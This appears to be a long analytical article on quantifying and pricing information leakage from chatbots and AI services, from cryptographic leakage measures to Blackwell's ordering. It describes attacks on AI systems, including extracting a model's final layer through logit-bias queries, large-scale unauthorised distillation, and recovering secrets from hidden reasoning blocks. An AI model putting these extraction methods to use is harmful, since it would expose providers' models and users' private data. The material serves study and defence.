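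Usable information is also easier to estimate from samples. One popular estimator of mutual information can't give a value above the logarithm of its batch size, so with batches of 1,024 samples its estimate can't exceed 10 bits, however large the leak is. Xu and colleagues proved limits on the error in estimating usable information, and these limits depend on how complicated the rules in V are.

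The weakness is that somebody has to choose V. For an encrypted message, V can reasonably leave out rules that break the cipher, because breaking it would require solving a problem that mathematicians believe is very hard. No comparable problem protects the sizes and timings of packets. If the usable information in a chatbot's traffic is much lower than the mutual information, that may only be because nobody has yet trained a good enough classifier.

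### Automating the search for the best attack

An evaluator can reduce the dependence on skill by letting software choose the attack. Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Information leakage detection through approximate Bayes-optimal prediction*, used automated machine learning, which tries many kinds of model and many settings and keeps what works best. They compared the resulting predictor with a blind one that knows only how common each secret is:

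leakage score = average penalty of the blind predictor − average penalty of the best predictor

The penalty can be the share of wrong guesses or the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true secret. With log-loss, the score equals the mutual information if the predictor is perfect, but a real predictor's score only approximates it, for the same reasons that perceived information does.

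Gupta and colleagues also tried to estimate mutual information from accuracy alone. A given error rate is compatible with a range of values, so they took the midpoint. This works badly if some secrets are more common than others. Suppose a yes/no secret is "yes" 30% of the time and nothing leaks. The best predictor always says "no" and is wrong 30% of the time. A 30% error rate is compatible with a leak of anywhere from 0 to 0.28 bit, so the method gives an estimate of 0.14 bit when the true value is zero. The version based on log-loss avoids this false alarm.

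The method concludes that a system leaks if its leakage estimates are significantly above zero after correcting for running many tests. Gupta and colleagues applied it to servers running OpenSSL, where a slight difference in how a server reacts to badly formed messages can let an attacker decrypt someone else's traffic. It did better than existing methods on these servers and on artificial data. The version that worked well on the servers first adjusted the model's probabilities to make them less over- or underconfident.

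This is probably the easiest of the cryptographers' methods to apply to chatbots, since it needs only labelled examples and doesn't assume that all secrets are equally likely. A positive result is strong evidence of a leak, but a result near zero means only that the software found no leak in the samples it had.

### Scoring a design before anyone attacks it

Attacks come late in a product's life, when changes are expensive, so computer architects have looked for scores they can calculate while designing a processor. Side-channel attacks depend on recognising patterns in what the victim's program does, so *Side-channel Vulnerability Factor*, published in 2012, defines its score as the correlation between patterns in the program's actual behaviour and the patterns an attacker can observe. The score is high when moments that look alike in the program also look alike to the attacker.

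The method showed that cache design features affected the leak in combination, so testing them one at a time could mislead. It also showed that a feature designers had thought of as a protection, which divides the cache between programs as needed, could itself leak information.

The score did not account for the secret itself. A program may do many things unrelated to its key, and a processor could hide nearly all of them while exposing the few steps that matter. The examples given in support of the score also show the limits of such a number. A fairly simple attack had worked on a system that scored 0.73, but attackers had also broken a system that scored only 0.27, by training a neural network to filter out the noise. The lower score correctly suggested that the attack would be harder, but it did not mean that the system was safe.

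Metior, presented by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023, returned to information theory. It evaluates defences that disguise a program's use of shared hardware, for instance by placing data in the cache at random. According to SecurityWeek's *New MIT Framework Evaluates Side-Channel Attack Mitigations*, the analyst models the victim's and the attacker's use of the hardware as random variables, and traces how information flows from victim to attacker through the defence.

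Metior therefore accounts for what the attacker does, and this revealed that one known attack on randomised caches did not always work as intended. The attack was supposed to make its own data collide with particular pieces of the victim's, but in some configurations it worked by detecting how much of the cache the victim was using. A designer who had only blocked the collisions would have missed this leak.

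But the analysis covers only the strategies that somebody has modelled, so it leaves out attacks that combine the cache with a channel outside the model, such as network traffic. It also measures how much information leaks without measuring what that information is worth to an attacker.

### Why a key is easier to score than a prompt

Cryptographic evaluation works well partly because all keys are equally likely. An evaluator knows exactly how often a blind attacker would succeed, so any improvement must come from the leak. But prompts and answers are full of predictable phrases. An attacker who recovers half the words of a polite reply may have guessed many of them from knowing how chatbots write, so the success rate means little without the score of an attacker who saw no traffic.

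A key is also almost useless to an attacker unless all of it is right, or close enough that the attacker can search for the rest. It is therefore reasonable to count each attack on a key as a success or a failure. The same standard would count a reconstructed prompt as a failure if it said "physician" where the user wrote "doctor", although it would reveal just as much about the user. A competitor copying a model doesn't need the exact weights either.

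An attacker who thinks they have found a key can check it by decrypting something. This is why cryptographers take a ranking of candidate keys seriously even if the true key is not first, since a computer can quickly test the ones above it. In Alhalawani and colleagues' attack on a home computer, the correct word had a median rank of 54. Taking 54 candidates for each of ten words would give about 2 × 10¹⁷ possible prompts. A language model could discard most of them as nonsense, but an eavesdropper often cannot confirm which of the rest the user typed. Attacks on a shared prompt cache are an exception, because a fast reply can confirm a guess. Someone who has copied a model can compare its answers with the original's, but only on the questions they think to ask.

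Repetition also affects how much an attacker can learn. A chip uses the same key many times, so an attacker can average thousands of noisy readings and turn a small leak into a large one. The same applies to a model's weights, which stay fixed while the model answers millions of requests. But a user may type a sensitive question only once, in which case the attacker gets only one reading.

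## The view that leakage should be priced in money and effort

An attack can succeed and still not be worth carrying out. If it takes a week of work to recover a prompt worth $50 to the attacker, a sensible attacker won't bother, even if the attack scores well. Risk managers already reason this way about burglary and fraud. They compare the cost of a loss with the cost of preventing it, and they know that a thief who is blocked one way may try another.

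Bits, worst-case bounds and attack scores describe one leak in isolation. An attacker chooses among several ways to learn a secret, and won't pay more for a leak than the cheapest alternative costs. Someone who can buy a user's chat history for $10 won't spend $100 inferring it from packet sizes, so disguising the packets would not protect the user from that person.

### What a leak is worth after costs

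Let G be what the attacker expects to gain from the information, as calculated with a gain function. Let C be the cost of exploiting the leak, and A the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same information. The net value of the leak is

net value = min(G, A) − C

or zero if the result is negative. A sets an upper limit because an attacker who could have paid A anyway saves at most that amount by using the leak.

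The blackmailer from the earlier example gains $50 per user from the topic leak. Suppose watching a user's traffic costs $30, and a data broker may also be selling the topics of people's conversations:

| Broker's price per user | Best profit without the leak | Best profit with the leak | Net value of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No broker | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| $40 | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| $25 | $25 | $25 | $0 |

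The leak carries 1 bit in every row. With the broker charging $25, the blackmailer has no reason to watch the traffic at all.

The formula assumes that the other source is exactly as informative as the leak. If it isn't, the analyst has to compare profits directly. Suppose the blackmailer could watch the noisy topic leak for $5 per user. That leak is worth $25 before costs, so the profit is $20. Buying exact topics at $40 gives a profit of $10. The noisy leak therefore adds $10 per user, although the formula would give $20.

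Costs also depend on scale. An eavesdropper has to train a classifier before watching anyone, and can then use it on everyone whose traffic the network carries. If the classifier costs $9,000 to build and each user costs $5 to watch, the blackmailer saves $35 per user compared with a broker who charges $40. The classifier pays for itself after 258 users. The customer in the café might never see that many users, but an internet provider would see them within minutes.

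### The price of one layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) give some of the clearest prices for information about a model in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. With OpenAI's permission, they used ordinary queries to attack the last layer of five of its models. This layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list, called the width, is a clue to the size of the whole model.

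The attack works because the width is much smaller than the vocabulary. If the width is 2,048, every list of scores is a mixture of the same 2,048 basic lists. An attacker who collects more than 2,048 lists finds that each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and the number collected before this starts is the width. The same lists reveal the layer's weights, except for a mathematical transformation that the outputs don't determine. OpenAI's service showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers raised the scores of four tokens at a time until they had the complete list.

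| Model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The amounts cover only the queries. The 14 researchers' time must have cost far more, but anyone who repeated the attack could have skipped most of their work.

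Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wei and colleagues, which showed that an attacker on the same server as a model could learn the sizes of all its hidden layers. For someone who wanted only the width of ada's last layer, such a side channel was worth at most $1, because $1 of queries gave the same answer.

OpenAI and Google responded by changing their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the attack is ten times cheaper when one query can both raise a token's score and show the resulting probabilities. Forbidding that combination would have raised the cost of learning gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's width from $200 to about $2,000. A side channel that revealed the same width would then have been worth more to anyone prepared to pay that much, even though the side channel had not changed.

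These costs are a poor guide to what the layer is worth. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it, and no obvious way to extend the attack to the other layers, whose calculations are not linear. Theorists have since studied how to copy whole models through queries, but for much simpler models. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), for instance, concerns a class that includes hidden Markov models.

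### Copying a model through its answers

Companies that want the abilities of a rival's model can train their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Developers use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but in 2026 American laboratories reported that competitors were distilling their models without permission.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account. In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on the copying of American models. They accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024. The agencies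 said the companies kept their costs down by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

At a hypothetical five cents per exchange, 16 million exchanges would cost $800,000. In the blog Computer Architecture Today, Adnan Siraj Rakin quotes a rough estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. A company that wants only similar answers should therefore value stolen weights at much less than their owner spent on them, even after adding the cost of training a copy to the $800,000. The weights are worth more to someone who needs the exact model, for example to practise attacks on it in private.

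OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models write while working through a task. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models and did not break any encryption. They could have had the answers alone for the price of a subscription, so their extra effort suggests that they expected the hidden reasoning to be worth more.

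Providers can discourage copying by raising its cost or lowering its return. By October, early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggested that new defences had cut the data copiers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. If the copiers spent as much as before, each exchange they still collected would have cost them 10 to 100 times as much. The US agencies also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. The copier would then pay the same for worse training data, which lowers G and leaves C unchanged.

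### What a side channel adds to copying

Rakin argues that side channels alone cannot recover the weights of a large model. Researchers have used physical side channels to extract the architecture and weights of simple networks on small devices. On shared servers, they have identified architectures from cache timing, memory access patterns and the way a graphics processor switches between tasks. But a large language model has billions of weights, and Rakin knows of no side channel that can recover them reliably.

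On this argument, a leaked architecture is valuable mainly because it helps with other attacks. The attacker still has to find weights that produce the right behavior, usually by training a copy, and knowing the architecture gives that search a better starting point. Computer Architecture Today also suggests looking for rough facts about the weights, such as how many are zero, which are positive, and how many bits are used to store each one.

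The price of a leak that reveals a model's architecture is the amount it saves someone copying the model. Suppose a competitor needs a million queries at one cent each to make an acceptable copy, but only 700,000 if it knows the architecture. The leak is then worth at most $3,000. If the competitor already knows that the model belongs to a particular family whose design is public, the leak is worth nothing.

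The copying campaigns suggest that the saving may often be small. The accused companies trained models of their own design on Claude's answers, which didn't require matching Claude's architecture. An attacker who wants a close replica, perhaps to find inputs that fool the original, has more reason to pay for details of the architecture.

### Thieves who used what they found

Thieves seldom disclose what they do with stolen prompts. The security company Dragos got some evidence by planting bait, as *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported in November. Dragos researchers put fake secrets into about two million prompts and watched for anyone who used them. They sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). Each prompt contained unique web links and working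 credentials, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

Dragos was observing how leaked data was used. Attackers had broken into three companies that run models for others, where they could read prompts directly, without a side channel. In the largest breach, they took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. These requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attackers tested some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and tried to add users of their own. The keys were used in tens of thousands of calls to AWS.

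This is direct evidence that somebody thought the keys were worth some effort, but not that the keys were the most valuable thing in the prompts. A thief who reads about someone's illness can wait, sell the information or write to the victim, and Dragos would not see any of this. An experiment that planted fake confessions, each with its own email address, might show whether blackmailers were also reading the prompts.

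Thieves also act quickly because a stolen key loses all its value when the owner cancels it. They have less reason to hurry with a stolen medical history, which nobody can cancel.

A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence than the use of a key, because automatic software can leave the same trace as a person who reads the prompt. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the systems of MiniMax, a Chinese AI laboratory, opened the links in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models. MiniMax later explained that its security monitoring had automatically extracted links from some requests and visited some of them.

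The same article describes a way to get prompts without a break-in. On one marketplace for AI services, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price, and a seller who switches on logging can read and keep what customers send. The sellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, and they tried the planted logins one attempt at a time. Such a seller pays almost nothing for a prompt and may make a profit on answering it. Someone who already has the text would gain nothing by inferring its topic from encrypted packets.

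### Secrets that were already in plain sight

A study from August 2026 shows how much an alternative source can matter. Some providers send a model's hidden reasoning back to the user's computer as encrypted blocks, and developers have published logs of their sessions without knowing what the blocks contained. The researchers recovered 367 personal details and 182 credentials from 315,320 such blocks, according to the abstract that Schneier reproduced in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026).

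The attack yielded about one credential for every 1,700 blocks, so it is profitable only if an average credential is worth more than the cost of processing that many blocks. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found private information in 0.3% of blocks and 4.9% of the 6,708 sessions. An attacker who could tell in advance which sessions were promising would therefore pay much less for each secret.

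Much of the personal information in the total was not worth having because it described people invented by benchmark designers, complete with names, passports and payment cards. But real users' sessions contained 62 distinct keys for online services, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys.

Including other kinds of sensitive item, the researchers found 704 in the hidden reasoning from real users' sessions. All but 64 also appeared in the visible part of the same session, where anyone could read them for free. The hidden blocks would therefore have given an attacker only those 64 additional items, about 9% of the total. A measure based on the hidden blocks alone would have counted all 704.

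Tracking companies also have a cheap way to learn what conversations are about. Of the 42 chatbot platforms that Bekos and colleagues examined, 21 sent conversation titles to outside trackers. A title usually summarises the subject, so it reveals roughly what McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers were designed to infer from packet sizes. Packet sizes from those 21 platforms would therefore add little for a tracking company or someone who can buy its data.

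But the customer in the café probably can't buy the tracker's records, and neither can a government that the tracker refuses to deal with, so A is much higher for them. A provider would need to estimate the cost of alternatives separately for each kind of attacker, which brings back much of the uncertainty about who is attacking and why.

### Prices that nobody observes

The cost figures for OpenAI's models are unusually good because the company sold queries at a published price and confirmed the results. Most leaks have no such price. A query fee also shows only what an attack costs. An attacker who pays it presumably values the information at least that much, but a researcher who spends $4 to extract a layer of ada may want a publication rather than the layer itself.

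Even a published cost can leave out something important. DeepSeek put the cost of training one of its models at $5.6 million. The US agencies called this figure misleading because it excluded the true cost of the data they accused the company of taking from American models.

Effort is easier to observe than money, so schemes for certifying security chips rate an attack by factors such as the time, skill and equipment it needs. But analysts have to convert queries or hours into money before they can subtract them from the attacker's gain, and the conversion rate changes quickly. An automated tool may do in an hour what used to take an expert a month, making a leak profitable to exploit even though it reveals no more information than before.

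Defenders' spending also indicates how much they value their information. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for running models privately costs $6,950. A company that buys one only to keep its prompts off other people's servers evidently values the privacy of those prompts at $6,950 or more. The purchase gives no estimate of what a thief would pay for them.

### Small gains and large losses

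A more serious problem is that the attacker's profit may be tiny compared with the victim's loss. In the blackmail example, the topic leak does an average of $500 of harm per user, but the table of net values gave it a value of only $20 when there was no broker. Closing the leak would stop the blackmail and prevent all $500 of harm.

If a broker sells the same topics for $40, the leak's net value halves to $10. But the harm prevented by closing the leak falls from $500 to zero, because the blackmailer would buy from the broker and make the same accusations.

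Net value can still help a provider predict whether an attacker will act. When there is no broker, raising the attack's cost by slightly more than $20 per user would be enough to deter it, and a little padding might do that for a fraction of a cent per conversation. To decide whether the padding is worth buying, the provider should compare its price with the $500 of harm, not with the blackmailer's $20.

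In the breaches that Dragos found, losses had little connection to anyone's gain. OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to many companies that run models, and its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had removed three of them. According to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), one was apparently Phala. OpenRouter had been sending Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent nothing after 11 November. Dragos's bait keys opened only empty accounts, so they earned the thieves nothing. The thieves may have profited from real customers' requests, but Phala lost the traffic whether they did or not.

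A leak can also cost customers money even if no thief profits from it. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised people who had used three of them to treat every secret they had sent as exposed and to replace any that had leaked. MiniMax said it had recorded only links and internet addresses, and had found no sign that prompts reached outsiders apart from the visits to links. A careful customer would still have to spend time searching old prompts and replacing keys.

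### Attackers who are not trying to make a profit

A stalker may have very little money to pay for someone's address, while that person might give everything they own to keep it secret. A measure based on the attacker's willingness to pay would make the leak look less important because the stalker is poor.

Commercial prices can misstate both what a government would spend on information and what it costs the government to get it. An agency that wants to identify one dissident may spend far more than any commercial buyer would, because it doesn't need to earn the money back. It may also already control the network, so that watching one more person costs it almost nothing. The US agencies said that the Chinese government was likely aware of the copying campaigns. If a state sees catching up in AI as a matter of national security, a model's commercial price is a poor guide to what the state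 would spend on copying it.

Spies also care about staying undetected. Dragos noticed the thieves because they used the keys, whereas an eavesdropper who only records encrypted packets may leave no trace. An analyst can partly account for this by including the cost of being caught. Suppose breaking into a provider costs an agency $10 per target and has a one in five chance of discovery, which would do $200 of damage to the agency. The expected cost is then $50, so watching traffic for $30 is the better choice. For an agency, the damage might be a diplomatic crisis or the loss of a source, neither of which has a market price.

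## Whether one number can rank leaks, and whether leaks add up

The measures described so far rank even the four small leaks differently. Mutual information gives the topic leak and the parity leak the same score, but the blackmailer would pay up to 50 for the first and nothing for the second. A theorem from statistics shows that no formula can rank every pair of leaks correctly for every attacker.

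### When one leak is worse for everyone

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell asked when one experiment is at least as informative as another for every decision that anyone might base on it. His answer also applies to leaks. Leak A is a degraded version of leak B if someone who sees B could produce A from it without knowing the secret, by merging, discarding or randomly altering what they see. In terms of channel tables, this means that

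A = B × R

where × is matrix multiplication and R is a table of the probability of each new observation given each old one. By Blackwell's theorem, B is at least as useful as A to every attacker, whatever they want and whatever they believed beforehand, exactly when A is a degraded version of B.

The noisy topic leak is a degraded version of the topic leak, because an attacker who knew the true topic could swap it for the wrong one a quarter of the time. It is also a degraded version of a "dropout leak", which shows the true topic half the time and otherwise shows nothing. An attacker who tosses a coin whenever the dropout leak shows nothing will name the right topic three times in four, which reproduces the noisy topic leak. Both leaks therefore have a guessing probability of 75%, but the dropout leak is at least as good for every attacker and much better for some. For example, a blackmailer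 who loses 300 for a wrong accusation gets nothing from the noisy topic leak but 25 per user from the dropout leak.

In *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering*, McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2014) proved the theorem in the gain-function form that security researchers use. Alvim and colleagues had already proved the easy direction, that having B never leaves an attacker worse off than having A, because the attacker can degrade B to A and then do whatever they would have done with A.

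The proof of the harder direction represents each channel table as a point in space, with one coordinate per entry. The degraded versions of B form a convex shape, because any mixture of two of them is also a degraded version of B. If A is not among them, its point lies outside the shape, and a plane can separate the two. The direction perpendicular to that plane has one number for each combination of secret and observation, so it can serve as a gain function. With that gain function and equally likely secrets, an attacker does strictly better with A than with B.

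McIver and colleagues acknowledged that the attacker constructed in this way might not resemble anyone real, but argued that it is prudent to assume as little as possible about attackers. They also pointed to a common special case, in which no column of B's table is a weighted sum of the others. The attacker who prefers A can then be someone who only wants to guess some property of the secret, which is an ordinary aim.

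### Pairs of leaks with no agreed order

Blackwell's order is partial and leaves many pairs of leaks unranked. Suppose an advertiser earns 100 for correctly guessing a user's language and nothing for a wrong guess. Without a leak, the advertiser is right half the time and earns 50 on average. The language leak raises this to 100, so it is worth 50 to the advertiser, while the topic leak is worth nothing. For the blackmailer, the topic leak is worth 50 and the language leak nothing. The advertiser and the blackmailer rank the leaks in opposite orders, so a score that puts either leak first is wrong for one of them, and a tie is wrong for both.

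The four small leaks make six pairs, and the order ranks only one of them, the topic leak and its noisy version.

Testing a measure under every possible prior does not solve the problem. McIver and colleagues give two channels that can be illustrated with a request about health, cooking or politics. An "elimination leak" rules out one of the two wrong topics, chosen at random. An "alarm leak" triggers an alarm for three quarters of political requests and a third of the others. However common each topic is, the elimination leak gives an attacker at least as good a chance of naming the topic in one guess as the alarm leak does. If the topics are equally common, the elimination leak also has higher mutual information (0.58 bit against 0.12) and higher maximal leakage (0.58 bit against 0.50).

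A censor who only wants to know whether a request is political would choose the alarm leak, even though three reasonable measures rank the elimination leak higher. With the elimination leak, the censor can do no better than always answer "not political", which is right 67% of the time even without a leak. The alarm leak raises the censor's accuracy slightly, to 69%.

A provider that has decided which attacker to worry about can still rank every leak by its value to that attacker. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) notes that ratios and differences put two channels in the same order for a given attacker and prior, so the provider can use either. A number can also rank a restricted family of leaks correctly for every attacker. If several leaks report the topic and differ only in how often they are right, their accuracy is enough to rank them, because an attacker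 can always degrade a report that is 90% reliable into one that is 75% reliable. Maximal leakage is an upper limit on what any attacker in its class can gain, even though it cannot rank leaks for each of them.

Researchers can also measure how close two leaks come to having an agreed order. Designers of differentially private systems need this because two systems with the same reported privacy setting can protect people differently at other settings. *Beyond the Calibration Point* (2024) compares the systems' whole trade-off curves, which show the lowest rate of misses an attacker can achieve for each rate of false alarms. If the curves cross, neither system is better against every attacker. The paper finds the smallest shift, applied to both error rates, that would make one system at least as protective as the other against every attacker. If the shift is 0.001, a designer who treats the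 systems as ranked ignores a difference of only 0.1 percentage points in each error rate, but if it is 0.2, the designer needs to know more about the attacker.

### When padding and delay count as degradation

Evaluating a defence is easier than ranking unrelated leaks, because the provider only has to compare its own traffic before and after the change. If the defended traffic is a degraded version of the original, no attacker can expect to do better with it. The provider can establish this without a number, but would need one to decide whether the defence was worthwhile.

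The test is whether somebody who saw the original packets, but not the text inside them, could have produced the defended packets. Rounding every packet up to the next multiple of 100 bytes passes. So does adding random padding that doesn't depend on the text, or sending tokens in batches of ten. Padding only the answers that the service considers sensitive fails, because somebody who saw only the original packets wouldn't know which answers to pad. The padding might then identify sensitive conversations that the original packet sizes did not reveal.

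The guarantee holds only on average, and a single run can still favor the attacker, as in the health database example that Soares and colleagues imagined.

A defence can also pass the test and still leave the system easy to attack. Terauchi and Antonopoulos, in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, studied holding each reply until the next of a few fixed times. One of their examples is a login program that compares a guess with the password bit by bit and stops at the first wrong bit. The time it takes reveals how many leading bits are right, so an attacker can find a 64-bit password in 64 guesses. If the program replies only after every 32nd step, an attacker who wants to be certain of the password needs about 4 billion guesses or more.

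Their other example already has only two possible reply times. The attacker names a position in the secret, and the reply is fast or slow depending on the bit there. Sorting the replies into two fixed times therefore changes nothing, and 64 queries reveal a 64-bit secret. Counting possible observations gives a leak of 1 bit, which is correct for one query but doesn't show that the next query will reveal a different bit.

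Terauchi and Antonopoulos proved that delaying replies to fixed times protects a system if its ordinary output is secure and its timing doesn't depend on the attacker's input. The timing may depend on the secret, but repeated queries then reveal the same information. A shared prompt cache doesn't meet the timing condition, because reply speed depends on whether the attacker's guess matches the stored text. According to *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-deterministic Timing Behavior* (2018), the boundaries between the fixed times blur on real machines. This weakens the defence, but it still reduces the leak considerably.

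### Two worthless leaks that are worth 50 together

On its own, the parity leak or the language leak is worth 0 to the blackmailer, but together they are worth 50 per user because they reveal the topic. If the parity leak shows pair A, the request was either health/English or cooking/French. If the language leak also shows English, the request was health/English. Every other combination identifies the request in the same way.

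Something similar can happen with real timings. An attacker who sends test queries to measure a server's load learns nothing about another user's prompt from those queries alone. But if the attacker can also see when that user's packets arrive, they can correct the arrival times for the server's load and get a much cleaner signal.

Other leaks are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Two copies of the topic leak are worth 50, not 100, because the second repeats the first. Repeated noisy observations fall in between, and their value can rise unevenly. Suppose the noisy topic leak reports on the same request up to three times, with independent errors. The last two columns show the value of these reports to two blackmailers. Both gain 100 from a correct accusation, but the first loses 100 from a wrong one and the second loses 300.

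| Reports | Mutual information | Maximal leakage | Differential privacy (ε) | Wrong accusation costs 100 | Wrong accusation costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 bit | 0.58 bit | 1.1 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 bit | 0.58 bit | 2.2 | 25 | 18.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 bit | 0.75 bit | 3.3 | 34.4 | 18.75 |

With three reports on each user, the first blackmailer accuses anyone with at least two "health" reports. The majority is right 27 times in 32, or about 84% of the time, so the value per user is 100 × (27/32 − 1/2), or about 34.4.

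The second report is worth nothing to this blackmailer. If it agrees with the first, his decision stays the same, and if it disagrees, the odds are even and an accusation gains nothing on average. The other blackmailer needs odds better than three to one to accuse anybody. One report never gives him those odds, but two reports of "health" give nine to one. A single report is therefore worth nothing to him, and a pair is worth 18.75. A third report adds nothing, because two reports of "health" out of three give the same three-to-one odds as a single report.

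These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If a classifier misreads a question because the user worded it strangely, running it three times on the same packets gives the same wrong answer each time, so the three reports are worth no more than one.

### What the rules for adding leaks assume

For mutual information, the rule for adding the bits from two observations can be written as

I(X;Y₁,Y₂) = I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂|Y₁)

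where the last term is what the second observation adds to the first. If the secret is the topic, the language leak contributes 0 bits. The parity leak then contributes 1 bit, although it would contribute 0 on its own. The rule always holds, but an analyst who has measured the two leaks separately doesn't know the last term.

The sum of the separate scores can be treated as an upper limit only if the observations are independent once the secret is fixed. The language and parity leaks fail this condition when the secret is the topic, because among health requests the parity leak shows pair A exactly when the language is English. Adding their scores would give an upper limit of 0 bits, although together the two leaks reveal 1 bit.

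If the analyst instead defines the secret as the whole request, the shortcut works. The secret then completely determines each leak, each leak scores 1 bit, and the total of 2 bits is correct. Counting everything the user sent as the secret is therefore safer, even when the attacker wants only one part of it. The shortcut can still fail if two observations share noise, such as the server's load.

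Maximal leakage has a similar rule. Issa and colleagues proved that when an attacker makes separate observations of unrelated secrets, the total leakage equals the sum of the individual leakages. For several observations of one secret, the sum is an upper limit if the observations are independent once the secret is fixed. The total can be well below that limit, as with three noisy reports that have a combined maximal leakage of 0.75 bit but separate leakages that sum to 1.75 bits.

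Differential privacy has the most convenient rule. The values of ε add up if each step uses fresh noise and protects the same pairs of secrets. This holds even if an attacker chooses the second query after seeing the first answer, as long as each step keeps its guarantee whatever happened before. But if the protected secret is only the topic, the language and parity leaks each have an ε of 0, while their combined ε is infinite.

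No equally simple rule exists for the value to a particular attacker. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) derives limits on the g-leakage of combined channels from the g-leakage of their parts. An analyst can also get an upper limit for the combination by replacing a complicated channel with a simpler one that leaks at least as much.

Blackwell's order is more reliable than the scores when leaks are combined. If padding degrades the packet sizes using its own independent randomness, packet sizes and timing together are no more useful to an attacker than before, because an attacker with the original data could degrade the sizes and leave the timing alone. The provider can know this without measuring the timing leak. McIver and colleagues also cite a converse result for a simple programming language with hidden data. If one program is not a degraded version of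 another, it leaks more than the other inside some larger program, even by the ordinary one-guess measure. So the order matters even to a designer who cares only about an attacker's best single guess, if the component will be part of a larger system.

### Attackers who choose the next query

The blackmailer can only wait to see what the noisy topic leak reveals, but an attacker who sends queries can use each reply to choose the next query. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) represents such an attack as a tree. Each point in the tree is the set of secrets still possible. The attacker picks a query, and each possible reply leads to a smaller set.

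In their example, the key is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the attacker can choose from three queries. The first separates key 1 from the rest, the second separates 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, and the third separates key 4 from the rest. An attacker who starts with the second query can then choose the one that separates the two remaining keys, so two queries always find the key. An attacker who must choose both queries in advance always leaves one pair of keys unseparated. If the keys are equally likely, that leaves 0.5 bit of uncertainty on average.

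Köpf and Basin measure a system's resistance by the uncertainty that remains after n steps of the best possible attack. The result is a curve instead of a single number, and it can level off before the attacker knows everything. In an example in Bultan (2021), *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, the attacker can separate key 4 from the rest and the odd keys from the even ones, but can't distinguish key 1 from key 3 with any number of queries.

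Calculating the curve takes a great deal of computation. For ten possible inputs with two possible replies each, an exact search over attacks of five queries involves a factor of 10³². A common approximation is to pick the query that reveals most at each step, without planning ahead. This is far quicker but can miss the best attack, so the system may look more resistant than it is.

The model also assumes an attacker who knows the program's exact timing and has unlimited computing power. Rakotonirina and Köpf's *On Aggregation of Information in Timing Attacks* relaxes both assumptions by considering attackers who can only compare how long different inputs take. Two of its programs show how misleading a score for one observation can be. The running time of the "weight program" depends on how many 1s the key contains, while that of the "distance program" depends on how many bits of the key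 differ from the attacker's input.

For any given key, the two programs take the same time on an all-zero input, so any measure of that single observation must give them the same score, about 4.5 bits for a random 128-bit key. More queries to the weight program reveal nothing further, because its time doesn't depend on the input. With the distance program, the attacker can flip one bit of the input and see whether the reply gets faster or slower, which reveals the corresponding bit of the key, and can recover the whole key this way in 129 queries.

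The distance program is vulnerable because the attacker can vary one part of the running time while keeping the rest constant. When a program's parts are independent in this way, the effort needed for an attack may grow only linearly with the number of parts, instead of exponentially. When the parts are not independent, variations in the running times of two parts may cancel out and hide leaks that each part would have on its own.

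Attackers who cannot choose or see the inputs learn more slowly. Cryptographers often scramble each message with a random number before processing it, and *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, by Backes and Köpf, showed that this lowers the rate at which timings reveal the key. Chatbot users can't rely on that protection against others who share their cache, because those users choose their own prompts and can keep adjusting them.

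### Components that leak in combination

By 2023 researchers had found combinations of this kind in systems built around machine-learning models. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) attacked the filters that developers put before and after a model, including several meant to protect privacy. The attackers needed only the system's replies, so the leaks are not side channels in the strict sense. The paper compares them to error messages that have helped attackers break otherwise secure encryption.

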